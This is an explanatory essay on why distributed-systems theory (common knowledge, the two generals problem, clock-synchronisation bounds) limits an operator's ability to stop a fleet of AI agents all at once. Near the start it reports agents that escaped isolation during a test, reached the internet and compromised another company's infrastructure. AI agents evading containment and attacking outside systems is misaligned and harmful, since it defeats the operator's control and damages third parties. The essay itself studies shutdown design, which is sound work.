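# Limits on stopping many AI agents at once, and on what they can know together

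## What it takes to stop a fleet, and what it means for agents to know

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses and carries out actions such as running code, moving money or calling other services. Many operators run large numbers of agents on separate machines. A fleet is such a group of agents under one operator, including any that other agents have started, and its controller is the person or system that issues its stop orders and permissions. How far a controller can stop a fleet on command is partly a question about AI, but it is also an older question in the theory of distributed systems, the branch of computer science that studies machines that cooperate by sending each other messages. Since the 1980s, that theory has had an exact account of what separate machines can know about each other, which implies limits on some kinds of joint stop whatever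 software the machines run.

During a test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and got out to the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez argues more broadly that because many different actors control such systems, stopping activity in one place may leave it going in another. Legal texts still use the language of a single switch. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, and a bill introduced in Congress is titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

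Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Scribner notes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are still building ways to stop them. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has a product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials that the agents need. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. Running on many computers does not by itself put a system beyond control, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), halting one instance halts the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too.

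### What an order to stop can promise

Suppose an operator tells a regulator that it can stop all thousand of its agents. That could be a promise of several different things:

- Stop on receipt: each agent halts when the order reaches it, whatever the others do.
- All-or-none stop: if any agent halts, every agent must halt.
- Simultaneous stop: all agents halt at the same instant.
- Confirmed stop: afterwards, the controller knows that every agent has halted.
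- Re-scoping: the controller changes what running agents may do, without halting them.

Most emergencies require only stop on receipt. If agents are doing harm separately, each one that halts reduces the harm, and none of them should wait for the rest. An all-or-none stop matters where a half-stopped fleet is worse than a running one, for example when one agent debits an account and another credits the money elsewhere. An operator might want a simultaneous stop if agents still running could detect that others have halted and start replacements. An engineer about to restore a database from backup needs a confirmed stop of everything that writes to it.

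A simultaneous stop is always all-or-none too, but an all-or-none stop may take an hour from the first halt to the last. Confirmation is a separate matter. A controller can send out plain orders, collect a reply from each agent that has halted, and learn that the whole fleet has halted, although no agent knows anything about any other. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) grade coordination along similar lines in *Common knowledge revisited*. Events at different agents have perfect coordination if they happen together, coordination within ε if they happen no more than ε time units apart, and eventual coordination if, whenever one happens, all the others also happen at some time. A simultaneous stop needs perfect coordination, while an all-or-none stop with no deadline needs only eventual coordination.

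Even a perfectly coordinated halt does not recall actions in flight, which are actions an agent has already begun, such as a payment or a running job.

Stop on receipt needs only that each agent learn of the order. The other stops need somebody to know something about other agents. This is because, as *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows, if a fact must be true whenever an agent performs some action, the agent must know that fact whenever it performs that action. In one of the paper's examples, a cash machine may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When its line to the bank is down, it must turn away even a rich customer, because it can't distinguish her from a customer with an empty account. The general proof relies on an agent's behaviour depending only on the information it has. If the agent acts without knowing the required fact, it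 would also act in some possible situation where it has the same information but the fact is false, and so break the rule.

In an all-or-none stop, an agent must know before it halts that every other agent has halted or will halt. In a simultaneous stop, it must know that all the others are halting at that moment. In a confirmed stop, the controller must know that every agent has halted. The knowledge needed for re-scoping depends on the change. Taking the right to make payments away from every agent works like stop on receipt, but moving an exclusive right from one agent to another is safe only if the new holder knows that the old one has given it up.

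### Runs, histories and levels of knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) makes this notion of knowledge precise. It starts from a run, a complete description of one possible execution of the system. At each moment of a run, an agent has a local history, which consists of what it started with and everything it has sent, received and observed so far, including any clock readings. The system is the set of all runs that are possible given how the network behaves and the protocol, the rule that fixes what each agent does for each possible local history.

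Agent i knows φ at time t of run r, written K_i φ, if φ is true at every time t′ of every run r′ of the system where i has the same local history as it does at time t of run r.

The actual situation is always among those that fit the agent's history, so an agent can know only truths:

K_i φ → φ

Philosophers use this property, the knowledge axiom, to separate knowledge from belief. The definition does not involve probability, so if φ is false in even one possible run, however unlikely, the agent does not know φ.

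For a group of agents there are several grades of knowledge:

- E φ, "everyone knows φ", holds if K_i φ holds for each agent i in the group.
- E^k φ repeats "everyone knows that" k times, so that E^1 φ is E φ and E^(k+1) φ is E(E^k φ).
- C φ, "φ is common knowledge", holds if E^k φ holds for every k ≥ 1: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that these grades differ. In a group of children, only Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Let φ be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Everyone knows φ, since Alice sees Bob, Bob sees Alice and the clean children see both. But Alice sees mud only on Bob. She might be clean, as far as she can tell, and then Bob would see no mud. So she does not know that Bob knows φ, and E^2 φ fails. The father then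 announces to the group that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is. They all answer no. Bob would have said yes if he saw no mud, so Alice works out that he sees mud on someone, and it can only be her. Bob reasons likewise, and when the father asks again they both answer yes.

Each child already knew the fact that the father announced, but his announcement raised the group from E φ to E^2 φ, and in fact to C φ. Telling each child privately would not have helped. A controller that sends a thousand separate orders is like a father who tells each child privately.

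Common knowledge looks as if it needs infinitely many facts, but it also has a form without the infinite list:

C φ ≡ E(φ ∧ C φ)

In words, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows that φ is true and that φ is common knowledge. Logicians call C φ a fixed point because it appears on both sides of the equation. The equation has other solutions, such as a statement that is always false, but C φ is the greatest, meaning that every other solution implies it.

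If one agent knows that φ is common knowledge, then φ is common knowledge, since agents know only truths, and by the fixed-point equation every other agent knows this too. So when φ becomes common knowledge, the local histories of all the agents must change at the same moment. In the other direction, Moses proves that if agents can only halt simultaneously, then any fact the halt requires, such as that the controller has given the order, must be common knowledge among them when they halt. This is why timing uncertainty will cause so much trouble for simultaneous stops. The length of the infinite list does not cause this trouble. Fagin and colleagues point out that if each agent has only finitely many possible local states, C φ is equivalent to E^k φ for some large enough k, but is still no easier to attain.

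Messages between two agents move them up these levels slowly. Let A and B be agents on a network that can lose messages, and let φ be the fact that A has sent B an order to halt. When the order arrives, both agents know φ. But A's local history would be the same if the network had lost the order, so A does not know that B knows φ. B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows φ, but B's history would be the same if the acknowledgement had been lost, so B does not know whether it arrived. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived.

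| Messages that have arrived | What is newly true | Level for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | K_A φ | Only A knows φ |
| Order | K_B φ | E φ |
| Order and acknowledgement | K_A K_B φ | E^2 φ |
| Order, acknowledgement and a reply to it | K_B K_A K_B φ | E^3 φ |

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of "knows that", as Halpern and Moses observe, so a finite exchange on this network always leaves some level out of reach. The missing levels often don't matter. For example, a controller needs only one reply from an agent to confirm that it has halted. But if either all the agents must stop or none, no number of acknowledgements is enough on such a network. This result goes back to the two generals problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978 and which *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes as the first distributed problem proved unsolvable.

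### Knowing as having information

"Knows" in these definitions describes the information an agent has, not what a language model would say it believes, and it requires no awareness. Moses applies the word to a ten-line program and even to a bed lamp's switch. A switch in the OFF position "knows" that the lamp is dark, but a switch in the ON position does not "know" that the lamp is shining if any possible run contains a burnt-out bulb. An outside observer ascribes this knowledge, and the agent need not compute it. An agent with a stop order in its message queue already knows, in this sense, that the controller sent the order, even if the model has not yet processed it.

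That assumption favors the agents, which makes the negative results stronger. If an agent's full local history is consistent with another agent still running, no amount of reasoning can establish that the other has halted, even with a more capable model. The positive results also require the agent's software to detect the relevant information and act on it.

A language model can also produce the sentence "all agents have halted" when its history does not support it. Even if the sentence is true, the agent does not know it. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a different question in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, which is how approximate common knowledge might emerge among language-model agents. In their framework, agents align their beliefs through conversation in a coordination task with a key and a door. Agreement of this kind among a thousand agents would not amount to C φ.

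The definitions in this theory might not carry over to language-model agents, which differ from the machines it describes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent's output is a random sample, and that messages in natural language can drift in meaning as agents pass them on. Randomness is easier to deal with, since Halpern and Moses allow for it by counting an agent's random draws as part of its local history. Drift is a good reason to send stop orders as a fixed code instead of prose, and to have ordinary software around the model carry them out, so that no model has to interpret them.

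What an agent knows also depends on the rules the others follow. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example with two agents whose inputs, 0 and 1, are common knowledge. One agent outputs either the minimum or the maximum of the two inputs, without announcing its output. That output can be common knowledge only if the agent's rule is also common knowledge. Similarly, a reply of "stopped" shows that an agent has halted only if the protocol makes agents halt before sending it and the agent followed the protocol.

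### The example fleet and its network

To compare guarantees, we can use an example fleet of 1,000 agents and one controller. A message that arrives takes between 20 and 500 milliseconds. Each clock is within 10 milliseconds of true time, so any two clocks differ by at most 20 milliseconds. The clocks take their corrections from a separate time source, so trouble on the network that carries the orders does not affect their accuracy. The longest action lasts 60 seconds, so even if every order arrives, something an agent began just before halting may still be running 60.5 seconds after the controller sent the order. In examples that assume message loss, each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost, so an order sent once to every agent will miss ten of them on average.

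The number of agents, 1,000, is also an assumption. In one of Moses's examples, an agent has to print the largest value held anywhere in a network. Even after it has received every value, it may have to wait if it cannot rule out another machine with a larger one. Similarly, a controller with 1,000 replies cannot rule out a 1,001st agent if one of the others could have started it just before halting.

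Every guarantee for this fleet turns on three conditions: whether messages arrive, whether their delay has a bound, and how well the clocks agree. The first two decide what a controller can learn from silence. Say it sends an order to one agent, the order arrives after 80 milliseconds, and the protocol has the agent send no reply. What the controller knows then depends on what else could have happened:

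- If communication is not guaranteed, any message may be lost, and a sender who hears nothing cannot rule out that all its messages were lost. The controller never knows that the order arrived, and this is so whether the loss rate is 1% or one in a billion.
- If every message arrives but the delay is unbounded, messages may take arbitrarily long. The controller knows from the start that the agent will get the order at some time, but however long it waits, it never knows that the agent already has.
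- If every message arrives within 500 milliseconds, the controller knows after that time that the agent has the order, without any reply. Going by its own clock it should wait for 520 milliseconds, since the clock could be 10 milliseconds behind true time when it sends the order and 10 milliseconds ahead later.

Clocks let agents know something about each other even when no message is passing between them. When one agent's clock reads noon, every other clock in the fleet reads within 20 milliseconds of noon, so agents that already have an order to halt at noon can halt at nearly the same time. An agent that never received the order will keep running past noon, however accurate its clock, unless its standing instructions already told it to halt.

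## Why lost messages rule out an all-or-none stop

The example fleet loses 1% of its messages, which is enough to make an all-or-none stop impossible to guarantee. The proof comes from the coordinated attack problem, also called the two generals problem.

Halpern and Moses describe two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. A crossing normally takes an hour, but the messenger might get lost in the dark or be captured. Even though he gets through every time on this night, the generals can never agree on an attack.

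The generals' problem becomes a problem about stopping if two agents, A and B, replace the generals and a halt replaces the attack. Either both agents must halt or both must carry on. This is easier than the generals' task in one respect, because the agents need not halt at the same moment, but it is still impossible.

Two agents face this limit even if both want only to carry out the stop correctly. Halpern (2003) points out in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the generals are on the same team. We could give both generals the same payoffs, lowest if they fail to coordinate, higher if neither attacks and highest if both attack, and the problem would remain.

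### Removing the last message

Suppose A has received an order to halt and must bring B along. The obvious approach is to add acknowledgements until both agents can be sure. With each message sent once and a 1% chance of loss, this is what happens:

| Messages in the exchange | When each agent halts | Loss that splits the pair | Chance of a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A on sending it, B on receiving it | The order: A halts alone | 1% |
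| Order, acknowledgement | B on sending the acknowledgement, A on receiving it | The acknowledgement: B halts alone | 0.99% |
| Order, acknowledgement, reply | A on sending the reply, B on receiving it | The reply: A halts alone | 0.98% |
| 100 messages, each answering the one before | B on sending the last, A on receiving it | The last message: B halts alone | 0.37% |

Each extra acknowledgement only changes which message, if lost, leaves one agent halted and the other running. The last row looks better only because the exchange breaks off before the last message 63% of the time, and then neither agent halts.

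Perhaps some cleverer rule would work. The proof that none does rests on four premises:

- The network may lose any message, and an agent that hears nothing cannot rule out that the network lost everything it sent.
- What an agent does depends only on its local history.
- If no message ever arrives, neither agent halts.
- If either agent halts, the other also halts at some time.

Suppose a protocol satisfies all four, and that both agents halt in at least one of its possible runs.

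1. Among the runs where both agents halt, pick one in which the fewest messages have arrived by the time both have halted. Call this run R, and let d be the number of messages.
2. If d were zero, each agent would have the same local history as in a run where no message ever arrives. Each would then halt in that silent run too, which the third premise forbids. So d is at least one.
3. Take the last message that arrived in R before both had halted (either one, if two arrived together). Say that A sent it and B received it. By the first premise there is another possible run, R′, which is the same as R up to that moment, except that the network loses this message and every later one.
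4. In R, A received nothing later than that message before both had halted. Its local history up to that point is therefore the same in R′, so A halts in R′ as well.
5. By the fourth premise, B must also halt in R′. But at most d − 1 messages arrive in R′, and we chose R as the run with the fewest.

This is a contradiction, so there is no run in which both agents halt. A protocol that never lets one agent halt alone therefore never halts either agent, even in runs where every message arrives.

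Halpern and Moses first give this argument for generals who attack at the same moment, as an induction on the number of messages delivered. Step 5 requires only that B halts at some time, so the argument also covers the all-or-none stop. They state this stronger result as Proposition 10: if a protocol guarantees that whenever one party attacks, the other eventually attacks, then neither party ever attacks. A stop in which all agents halt within some fixed window is also all-or-none, so under these premises no protocol can guarantee it either.

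Putting a controller between A and B does not help. The last message to arrive has only one recipient, so at least one of the two agents does not receive it. That agent cannot tell whether the message arrived, so it halts either way. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of 1,000 agents.

### Why a joint halt needs common knowledge

The proof shows that acknowledgements fail. Halpern and Moses explain why they fail for a simultaneous stop by showing that the agents would need common knowledge, which messages on such a network cannot produce.

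Let ψ be the fact that both agents are halting now, and suppose a protocol guarantees that they halt only together. When A halts, consider every situation that fits A's local history. A halts in all of them, because its behaviour depends only on that history. B halts in all of them too, because the protocol is correct. So A knows ψ. The same goes for B, which means that at every moment of every run

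ψ → E ψ

They get from here to common knowledge with what they call the induction rule: if φ → E(φ ∧ ψ) holds throughout a system, then so does φ → C ψ. When φ and ψ are the same fact, the rule turns ψ → E ψ into ψ → C ψ. This works because every agent knows any statement that is true in every possible situation. Everyone therefore knows that ψ implies E ψ, so if everyone knows ψ, everyone also knows E ψ, which is written E^2 ψ. Repeating the step gives E^3 ψ and every level after that. This proves their Proposition 4, that whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Moses later proved a theorem about simultaneous halts that generalises this proposition to any fact the action requires.

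Next comes the question of what messages can make common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define "communication is not guaranteed" by two conditions:

- At any moment of any run, it is possible that no message arrives from then on.
- If an agent receives nothing for some period, there is a possible run in which its own history is the same and no other agent received anything in that period either.

Their Theorem 5 compares any run to a silent run with the same starting conditions and clock readings, but in which no message has arrived by time t. A fact is common knowledge at time t either in both runs or in neither.

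The proof relies on the fixed-point equation: when a fact is common knowledge, each agent in the group knows that it is. So if even one agent has the same history in two situations, the same facts are common knowledge in both. For an exchange of three messages, this links four possible runs:

| Run | Messages that arrive | Agent with the same history in the next run down |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Order, acknowledgement, reply | A, which cannot tell whether its reply arrived |
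| 2 | Order, acknowledgement | B, which cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived |
| 1 | Order | A, which cannot tell whether its order arrived |
| 0 | None | |

Anything that is common knowledge in run 3 is common knowledge in run 2, because A's history is the same in both. It is then common knowledge in run 1, because B's history is the same in runs 2 and 1, and in run 0, because A's history is the same in runs 1 and 0. The general proof is an induction on the number of messages received before time t. Each step goes to a run with fewer received messages that some agent can't tell from the previous run, until it reaches the run with none, however many messages were received in the first run.

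Corollary 6 combines Theorem 5 and Proposition 4. Neither agent halts in the silent run, so ψ is false there and cannot be common knowledge. Theorem 5 then implies that ψ is not common knowledge in any run with the same start and clock readings. Since the agents could halt together only if ψ were common knowledge (Proposition 4), they never halt.

Some facts can still become common knowledge under Theorem 5. If all agents can read one perfect clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. This also happens in the silent run, so it does not depend on messages. Halpern states that it can never become common knowledge that even one message has been delivered. Better clocks therefore do not make an all-or-none stop possible if the stop depends on an order arriving.

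In the muddy children puzzle, Alice and Bob needed only E^2 φ to work out that they were muddy, and a group with k muddy children needs only E^k φ. No value of k is enough for a coordinated attack, even though agents that exchange enough messages can reach E^k φ for any k.

### Allowing the second agent any amount of time

An all-or-none stop with no deadline does not need C ψ, because the agents need not halt together. It needs eventual common knowledge, the weaker form in which every agent comes to know at some time, with no bound on when. Write E^◇ φ for "each agent knows φ at some time in the run". Eventual common knowledge, C^◇ φ, is then the greatest solution X of

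X ≡ E^◇(φ ∧ X)

Halpern and Moses prove Proposition 10 using the fact φ that at least one agent has halted. An agent that halts knows φ. If the protocol is correct, it also knows that the other agent will halt at some time and will then know φ too. A version of the induction rule for E^◇ then gives C^◇ φ. But nobody halts in the silent run, so φ is never true there, and neither is C^◇ φ. Halpern and Moses also prove that if C^◇ φ holds at no time in the silent run, it holds at no time in any run with the same start and clock readings. So no agent halts in any of those runs.

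Their discussion includes a case in which every message arrives and the two generals go on acknowledging each other forever. Let φ now be the fact that General A is in favour of attacking. E^k φ holds after the kth message, so every finite level is eventually reached, but C^◇ φ never holds, even with infinitely many acknowledgements. This matters for stopping agents because an agent that halts must do so at some definite moment, and by then it has received only finitely many messages.

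### Which fleets satisfy the premises

| Premise | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| The network may lose any message for good | Agents on machines whose connection might never come back | Agents that read one shared memory; networks that always recover, with senders that keep resending |
| Actions depend only on local history | Agents whose own software decides when to halt | Agents that a single outside event halts, such as a power cut to a machine they share |
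| Nobody halts if no message arrives | Agents that run until someone tells them to stop | Agents with a preset end time, or with permissions that expire |
| One agent may never halt without the other | Operators who promise this in every case | Operators who promise it in, say, 99.99% of cases |

The first premise is about permanent loss. If every order eventually arrived, however late, A could halt as soon as it got the order, knowing that B would get it and halt too, and the all-or-none stop would work. Resending guarantees delivery only if the connection always comes back and the sender survives to use it. If a sender gives up after ten attempts, an order can still be lost permanently, so the premise holds. Even guaranteed delivery does not make the halts simultaneous, because the timing is still uncertain.

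Shared memory is another way to remove the problem. Halpern and Moses note that if what the agents know comes from a memory all of them can read, any fact one agent knows is common knowledge in the group. Twenty agents inside one program might share memory this way, but the example fleet's 1,000 separate machines do not.

The second premise still holds when a language model's output is random. If we fix all the random draws in advance, the protocol is deterministic, and the proof applies whichever draws we fixed. Randomised protocols can make a split unlikely, but they can't rule it out.

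Without the third premise, the problem has a trivial solution. Halpern explains that the condition that the generals have no initial plan to attack is there to exclude generals who attack whatever happens. The equivalent for a fleet is agents that are all instructed from the start to halt at six o'clock. They need no messages to do it, but the controller cannot use this instruction to stop them at three. A more useful way around the premise is to give the agents permissions that expire unless the controller renews them, so that silence means stop.

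Most deployed fleets probably satisfy the first three premises. They run on ordinary networks, each agent acts on what it has received, and the agents keep working until told to stop. Whether the theorem matters to a particular operator depends mainly on the fourth premise.

### Why emergency stops are unaffected

The stop-on-receipt rule does not satisfy the fourth premise, but it does not need to, because each agent can halt without knowing anything about the others.

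Suppose the agents in the example fleet are each attacking outside computers, and the controller sends every agent one order to halt. On average, 990 halt and ten carry on. The controller can then resend the order to any agent that has not replied. Under a strict all-or-none rule, all 1,000 would carry on, because no protocol can stop the fleet while guaranteeing that it is never partly stopped. A regulation requiring every emergency stop to be all-or-none would make things worse if operators took it literally.

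The argument assumes that a partial stop is better than none, which can be false even in an emergency. Suppose agent W monitors agent X, and X is dangerous when unwatched. If W halts but X misses the order, the partial stop has made things worse. This case still does not need an all-or-none stop, because the only harmful split is the one where W halts and X keeps running. To prevent it, X can halt when it receives the order, its software can then report the halt, and W can wait for that report before halting. If the network loses the report, W keeps watching an agent that has already halted, which wastes some computing time.

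Moses treats this as a case of ordered actions, where one action may happen only if another has happened first. The agent that acts second must know that the first has acted, and it can learn this from a single message. The second agent doesn't have to act, so the chain of acknowledgements never starts. An operator worried about partial stops can therefore check which agents would be dangerous to leave running without certain others. If the dependencies all run one way, halting the agents in the right order is enough.

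The theorem also does not rule out a change that only removes rights, such as a ban on new payments, because each agent can obey it separately. A controller can collect confirmations too, though it may wait forever for one that the network has lost.

### Two halves of one payment

Where both splits do harm, there is no safe order. Take two agents that move $10,000 between accounts at different banks. The debit agent takes the money out of one account and the credit agent pays it into the other. The controller sends both of them an order to halt before either has acted. There are four possible outcomes:

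| Debit agent | Credit agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | No money moves |
| Misses the order | Misses the order | The payment goes through |
| Misses the order | Halts | $10,000 leaves one account and reaches no other |
| Halts | Misses the order | $10,000 appears in one account without leaving another |

If each agent halts when it receives the order, the chance that exactly one of the two receives it is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.98%. In a fleet of 500 such pairs, each with a payment waiting, one round of orders would leave an average of about ten pairs with one agent halted and the other still running.

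That figure assumes that messages are lost independently, which may be least realistic when the agents most need to be stopped. Halpern gives congestion as one reason theorists have avoided putting probabilities on lost messages, because it often comes from hotspots in the network and its probability is extremely hard to characterise. A thousand malfunctioning agents could cause such congestion themselves, so that the orders to stop them are lost together.

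The agents could follow a rule that the credit happens only after the debit. That excludes the last outcome in the table, a credit without a debit, but the credit agent may still halt after the debit has gone through. Requiring the credit first would prevent a debit without a credit, but would again allow a credit without a debit. Acknowledgements do not help, for the reasons already given. No rule can both allow the pair to stop on command and exclude every split.

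Databases handle the same problem by adding a third state, in which a participant waits. In the standard method, called two-phase commit, a coordinator asks each participant whether it can carry out its part. A participant that answers yes reserves the money and gives up the right to cancel on its own. If all of them answer yes, the coordinator decides to go ahead and tells them so. Otherwise it tells them to cancel. A participant that has answered yes but has not received the decision can neither go ahead nor cancel, because the other participant may already have received it and acted.

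This prevents one participant from completing its part while the other cancels. But if the decision reaches the debit agent and never reaches the credit agent, the money leaves one account and the credit agent waits forever. That is consistent with Proposition 10, because the protocol does not guarantee that the second agent ever acts. All the participants can also end up waiting at once, because two-phase commit blocks if the coordinator fails, as Gray and Lamport (2004) note in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. They point to fault-tolerant consensus algorithms, which do not block as long as a majority of the processes are working. A participant that has lost contact with that majority still has to wait.

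For an AI fleet, this suggests applying the all-or-none requirement to the payments rather than to the agents. A stop order can halt both models on receipt, so they start no new payments, while ordinary transaction software finishes or cancels the payments already under way. That software must keep its record of what each agent promised even after the agent has halted, and some money may stay frozen until the connection returns. If both accounts are in the same database, this coordination is unnecessary because one machine can record the debit and the credit in a single step.

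## Why no fleet stops at exactly one instant

Guaranteed message delivery is enough for an all-or-none stop, but not for a simultaneous one. A simultaneous stop requires common knowledge that all the agents are halting, which they cannot gain if they are even slightly unsure about timing.

The proof from lost messages still works when messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. Halpern and Moses point out that it doesn't require permanent loss, only that an agent that has heard nothing cannot rule out that nobody else has heard anything either. As before, whatever is common knowledge at time t would also have been common knowledge if no message had arrived by then (their Theorem 7).

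The example fleet is better off because its messages take at most 500 milliseconds. Even with that limit, an order is generally not common knowledge half a second after the controller sends it.

### One message from R2 to D2

Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2, joined by a link that delivers every message. Delivery takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, and this is common knowledge between the processors. At time t_S, R2 sends D2 a message m without a timestamp, and D2 receives it at time t_D. The notation sent(m) means that R2 has sent m.

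1. D2 knows sent(m) at t_D.
2. R2 does not see the message arrive, so it has to allow for the slow case. It knows that D2 knows sent(m) only from t_S + ε.
3. D2 cannot tell how long the message took. Perhaps it arrived immediately, in which case R2 has to wait until t_D + ε before it knows that D2 knows. So D2 has to wait until t_D + ε as well before it knows that R2 knows this.
4. R2 has to allow for t_D being as late as t_S + ε. It therefore waits until t_S + 2ε before it can be sure that D2's wait is over.

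Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε. In symbols, (K_R K_D)^k sent(m) first holds at t_S + kε. Common knowledge requires this formula to hold for every k at once, so R2 and D2 never attain it.

This holds even when ε is small. In Fagin and colleagues' version of the story, Alice and Bob never attain common knowledge, even if messages always arrive within a nanosecond. After one second they would have reached a billion levels of knowing what the other knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many.

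In the example fleet, a message takes between 20 and 500 milliseconds to arrive. Suppose the controller sends one agent an order without a sending time, and both can measure elapsed time exactly. After 500 milliseconds the controller knows that the agent has the order, which is level 1. Each further level takes another 480 milliseconds, the difference between the longest and shortest delivery times, so level k takes 500 + 480(k − 1) milliseconds. The controller reaches level 2 after 0.98 seconds, level 10 after 4.82 seconds and level 100 after about 48 seconds.

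Let ε be one second, and suppose the message arrives at 12:00:01. D2 cannot rule out that R2 sent it at 12:00:01. If R2 did, R2 cannot rule out that it will arrive at 12:00:02. If it arrives then, D2 cannot rule out that R2 sent it at 12:00:02. Repeating these steps leads to a run in which R2 has not sent the message yet, whatever time it is now. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation along such a chain, so it never becomes common knowledge that R2 has sent the message.

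### What would make common knowledge possible

The obstacle is uncertainty about how long messages take, not slowness. If messages took exactly ε, both processors would know at t_S + ε that m had just arrived, and sent(m) would become common knowledge at that moment. The same would be true if the delay were exactly an hour.

A shared clock also works if R2 writes the sending time into the message. D2 may get the message early, and R2 may not know when, but at t_S + ε both see on the clock that the deadline has passed. The clock is not enough by itself. *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Moses, 1986) tells a version of the story in which R2 and D2 share a clock from the start but still fail as long as the message leaves out its sending time.

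Both remedies give the two processors a moment that they recognise together. Halpern and Moses's Lemma 2 shows why they need one. If even one member of a group knows that φ is common knowledge, then φ is common knowledge and every member knows it. So if even one member has the same local history in two situations, φ is common knowledge in both or in neither. This means that φ can become common knowledge only when every member's history changes at once. In the R2-D2 story, R2's history changes when it sends the message and D2's changes when the message arrives, and neither knows whether these happened at the same moment.

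A fleet could therefore use any new common knowledge as a signal to halt simultaneously, but a fleet that cannot get any cannot guarantee a simultaneous halt.

### Theorem 8

Real machines have neither exact delays nor a perfectly shared clock. Halpern and Moses call this temporal imprecision. Roughly, for any run and any agent, there is another possible run in which that agent does everything very slightly later, and no agent can tell the two runs apart.

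They show that two ordinary uncertainties, when each agent starts and how long messages take, are enough to cause it. Suppose that in some run of the fleet, agent A had started one millisecond later, with its clock set back to match. Suppose also that every message to A had taken one millisecond longer and every message from A one millisecond less. The other agents would still send and receive the same messages at the same times, and A would see the same events at the same readings of its own clock. This new run is possible as long as no message in the original run was within a millisecond of the shortest or longest possible delay.

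Now suppose φ is common knowledge at time t in the original run, and let B be any other agent.

1. B has the same history at time t in both runs. By Lemma 2, φ is also common knowledge at time t in the shifted run.
2. In the shifted run, A is one millisecond behind. Its history at time t is the one it had a millisecond before t in the original run. By Lemma 2 again, φ was already common knowledge in the original run at that earlier time.

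Each repetition of these two steps takes us back another millisecond, until we reach the start of the run. For a fleet that has been running for an hour, this takes 3.6 million repetitions. Some runs may only allow smaller shifts, but Halpern and Moses show that the argument still reaches the start. It follows that in a system with temporal imprecision, a fact is common knowledge at a given time if and only if it was common knowledge at the start of the run (Theorem 8).

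Agents can still have common knowledge of things that were fixed in advance, such as the protocol they all follow. But "we are all halting now" is false at the start, so it never becomes common knowledge, and no protocol can guarantee a simultaneous stop, though two agents might halt together by chance. This is true even of protocols that need no messages. If the operator sets every agent from the beginning to halt at six o'clock, the stop is all-or-none, but their clocks do not reach six at exactly the same instant.

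### How closely messages can align clocks

Theorem 8 does not say how far apart the halts must be. For agents that halt at an agreed clock time, this depends mainly on how closely their clocks agree. If the machines can set their clocks only by exchanging messages, there is an exact limit. Lundelius (1984), in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, a master's thesis that Nancy Lynch supervised at MIT, proved that no algorithm can guarantee that n clocks agree more closely than

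u(1 − 1/n)

where u is the difference between the longest and the shortest possible delay. The thesis makes things easy for the machines. Nothing fails, every machine can reach every other, and all the clocks run at exactly the right rate. They just start out showing different times.

For two machines on the example fleet's network, u is 480 milliseconds. In one possible run, messages from A to B take 20 milliseconds and messages from B to A take 500. In a second run, A's clock is set 480 milliseconds further ahead and A does everything 480 milliseconds earlier. Messages from A to B now take 500 milliseconds and messages from B to A take 20, which the network also allows. Each machine sends and receives the same messages at the same readings of its own clock in both runs, so it makes the same correction. An algorithm that aligned the clocks perfectly in the first run would therefore leave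 them 480 milliseconds apart in the second. No algorithm can keep the larger of the two errors below 240 milliseconds.

For n machines, Lundelius shifts one machine after another, which gives n runs that look the same to all of them. Let γ be the closeness that the algorithm guarantees, and let v_1 to v_n be the corrected clock readings in the first run at some moment after all the machines have finished in every run. Then v_n ≤ v_1 + γ. For each i from 2 to n, there is also a run in which machine i − 1 has been shifted and machine i has not, which gives

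v_(i−1) + u ≤ v_i + γ

Adding all n inequalities cancels the clock readings and leaves (n − 1)u ≤ nγ, which is the bound. For 1,000 machines, the bound is 479.5 milliseconds, almost the whole uncertainty.

A simple algorithm achieves this. Each machine sends its clock reading to all the others. When a reading arrives, the receiver adds the midpoint of the possible delays, here 260 milliseconds, to estimate what the sender's clock shows now. It then corrects its own clock by the average difference between these estimates and its own reading, counting its difference from itself as zero.

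The limit applies to what an algorithm can guarantee beforehand, and machines may do better when the network happens to be quick. Suppose every message takes at least 20 milliseconds. If a message and an immediate reply take 44 milliseconds together, each took between 20 and 24, so the two machines can align their clocks to within 2 milliseconds.

Any two clocks in the example fleet agree to within 20 milliseconds, which is about 24 times closer than 1,000 machines could guarantee by exchanging messages on the fleet's own network. The clocks must therefore get their time from a better source, such as satellite receivers or a time server on a path with much steadier delays. By the same formula, to align 1,000 clocks that closely, a separate network would need a delay uncertainty of no more than about 20 milliseconds.

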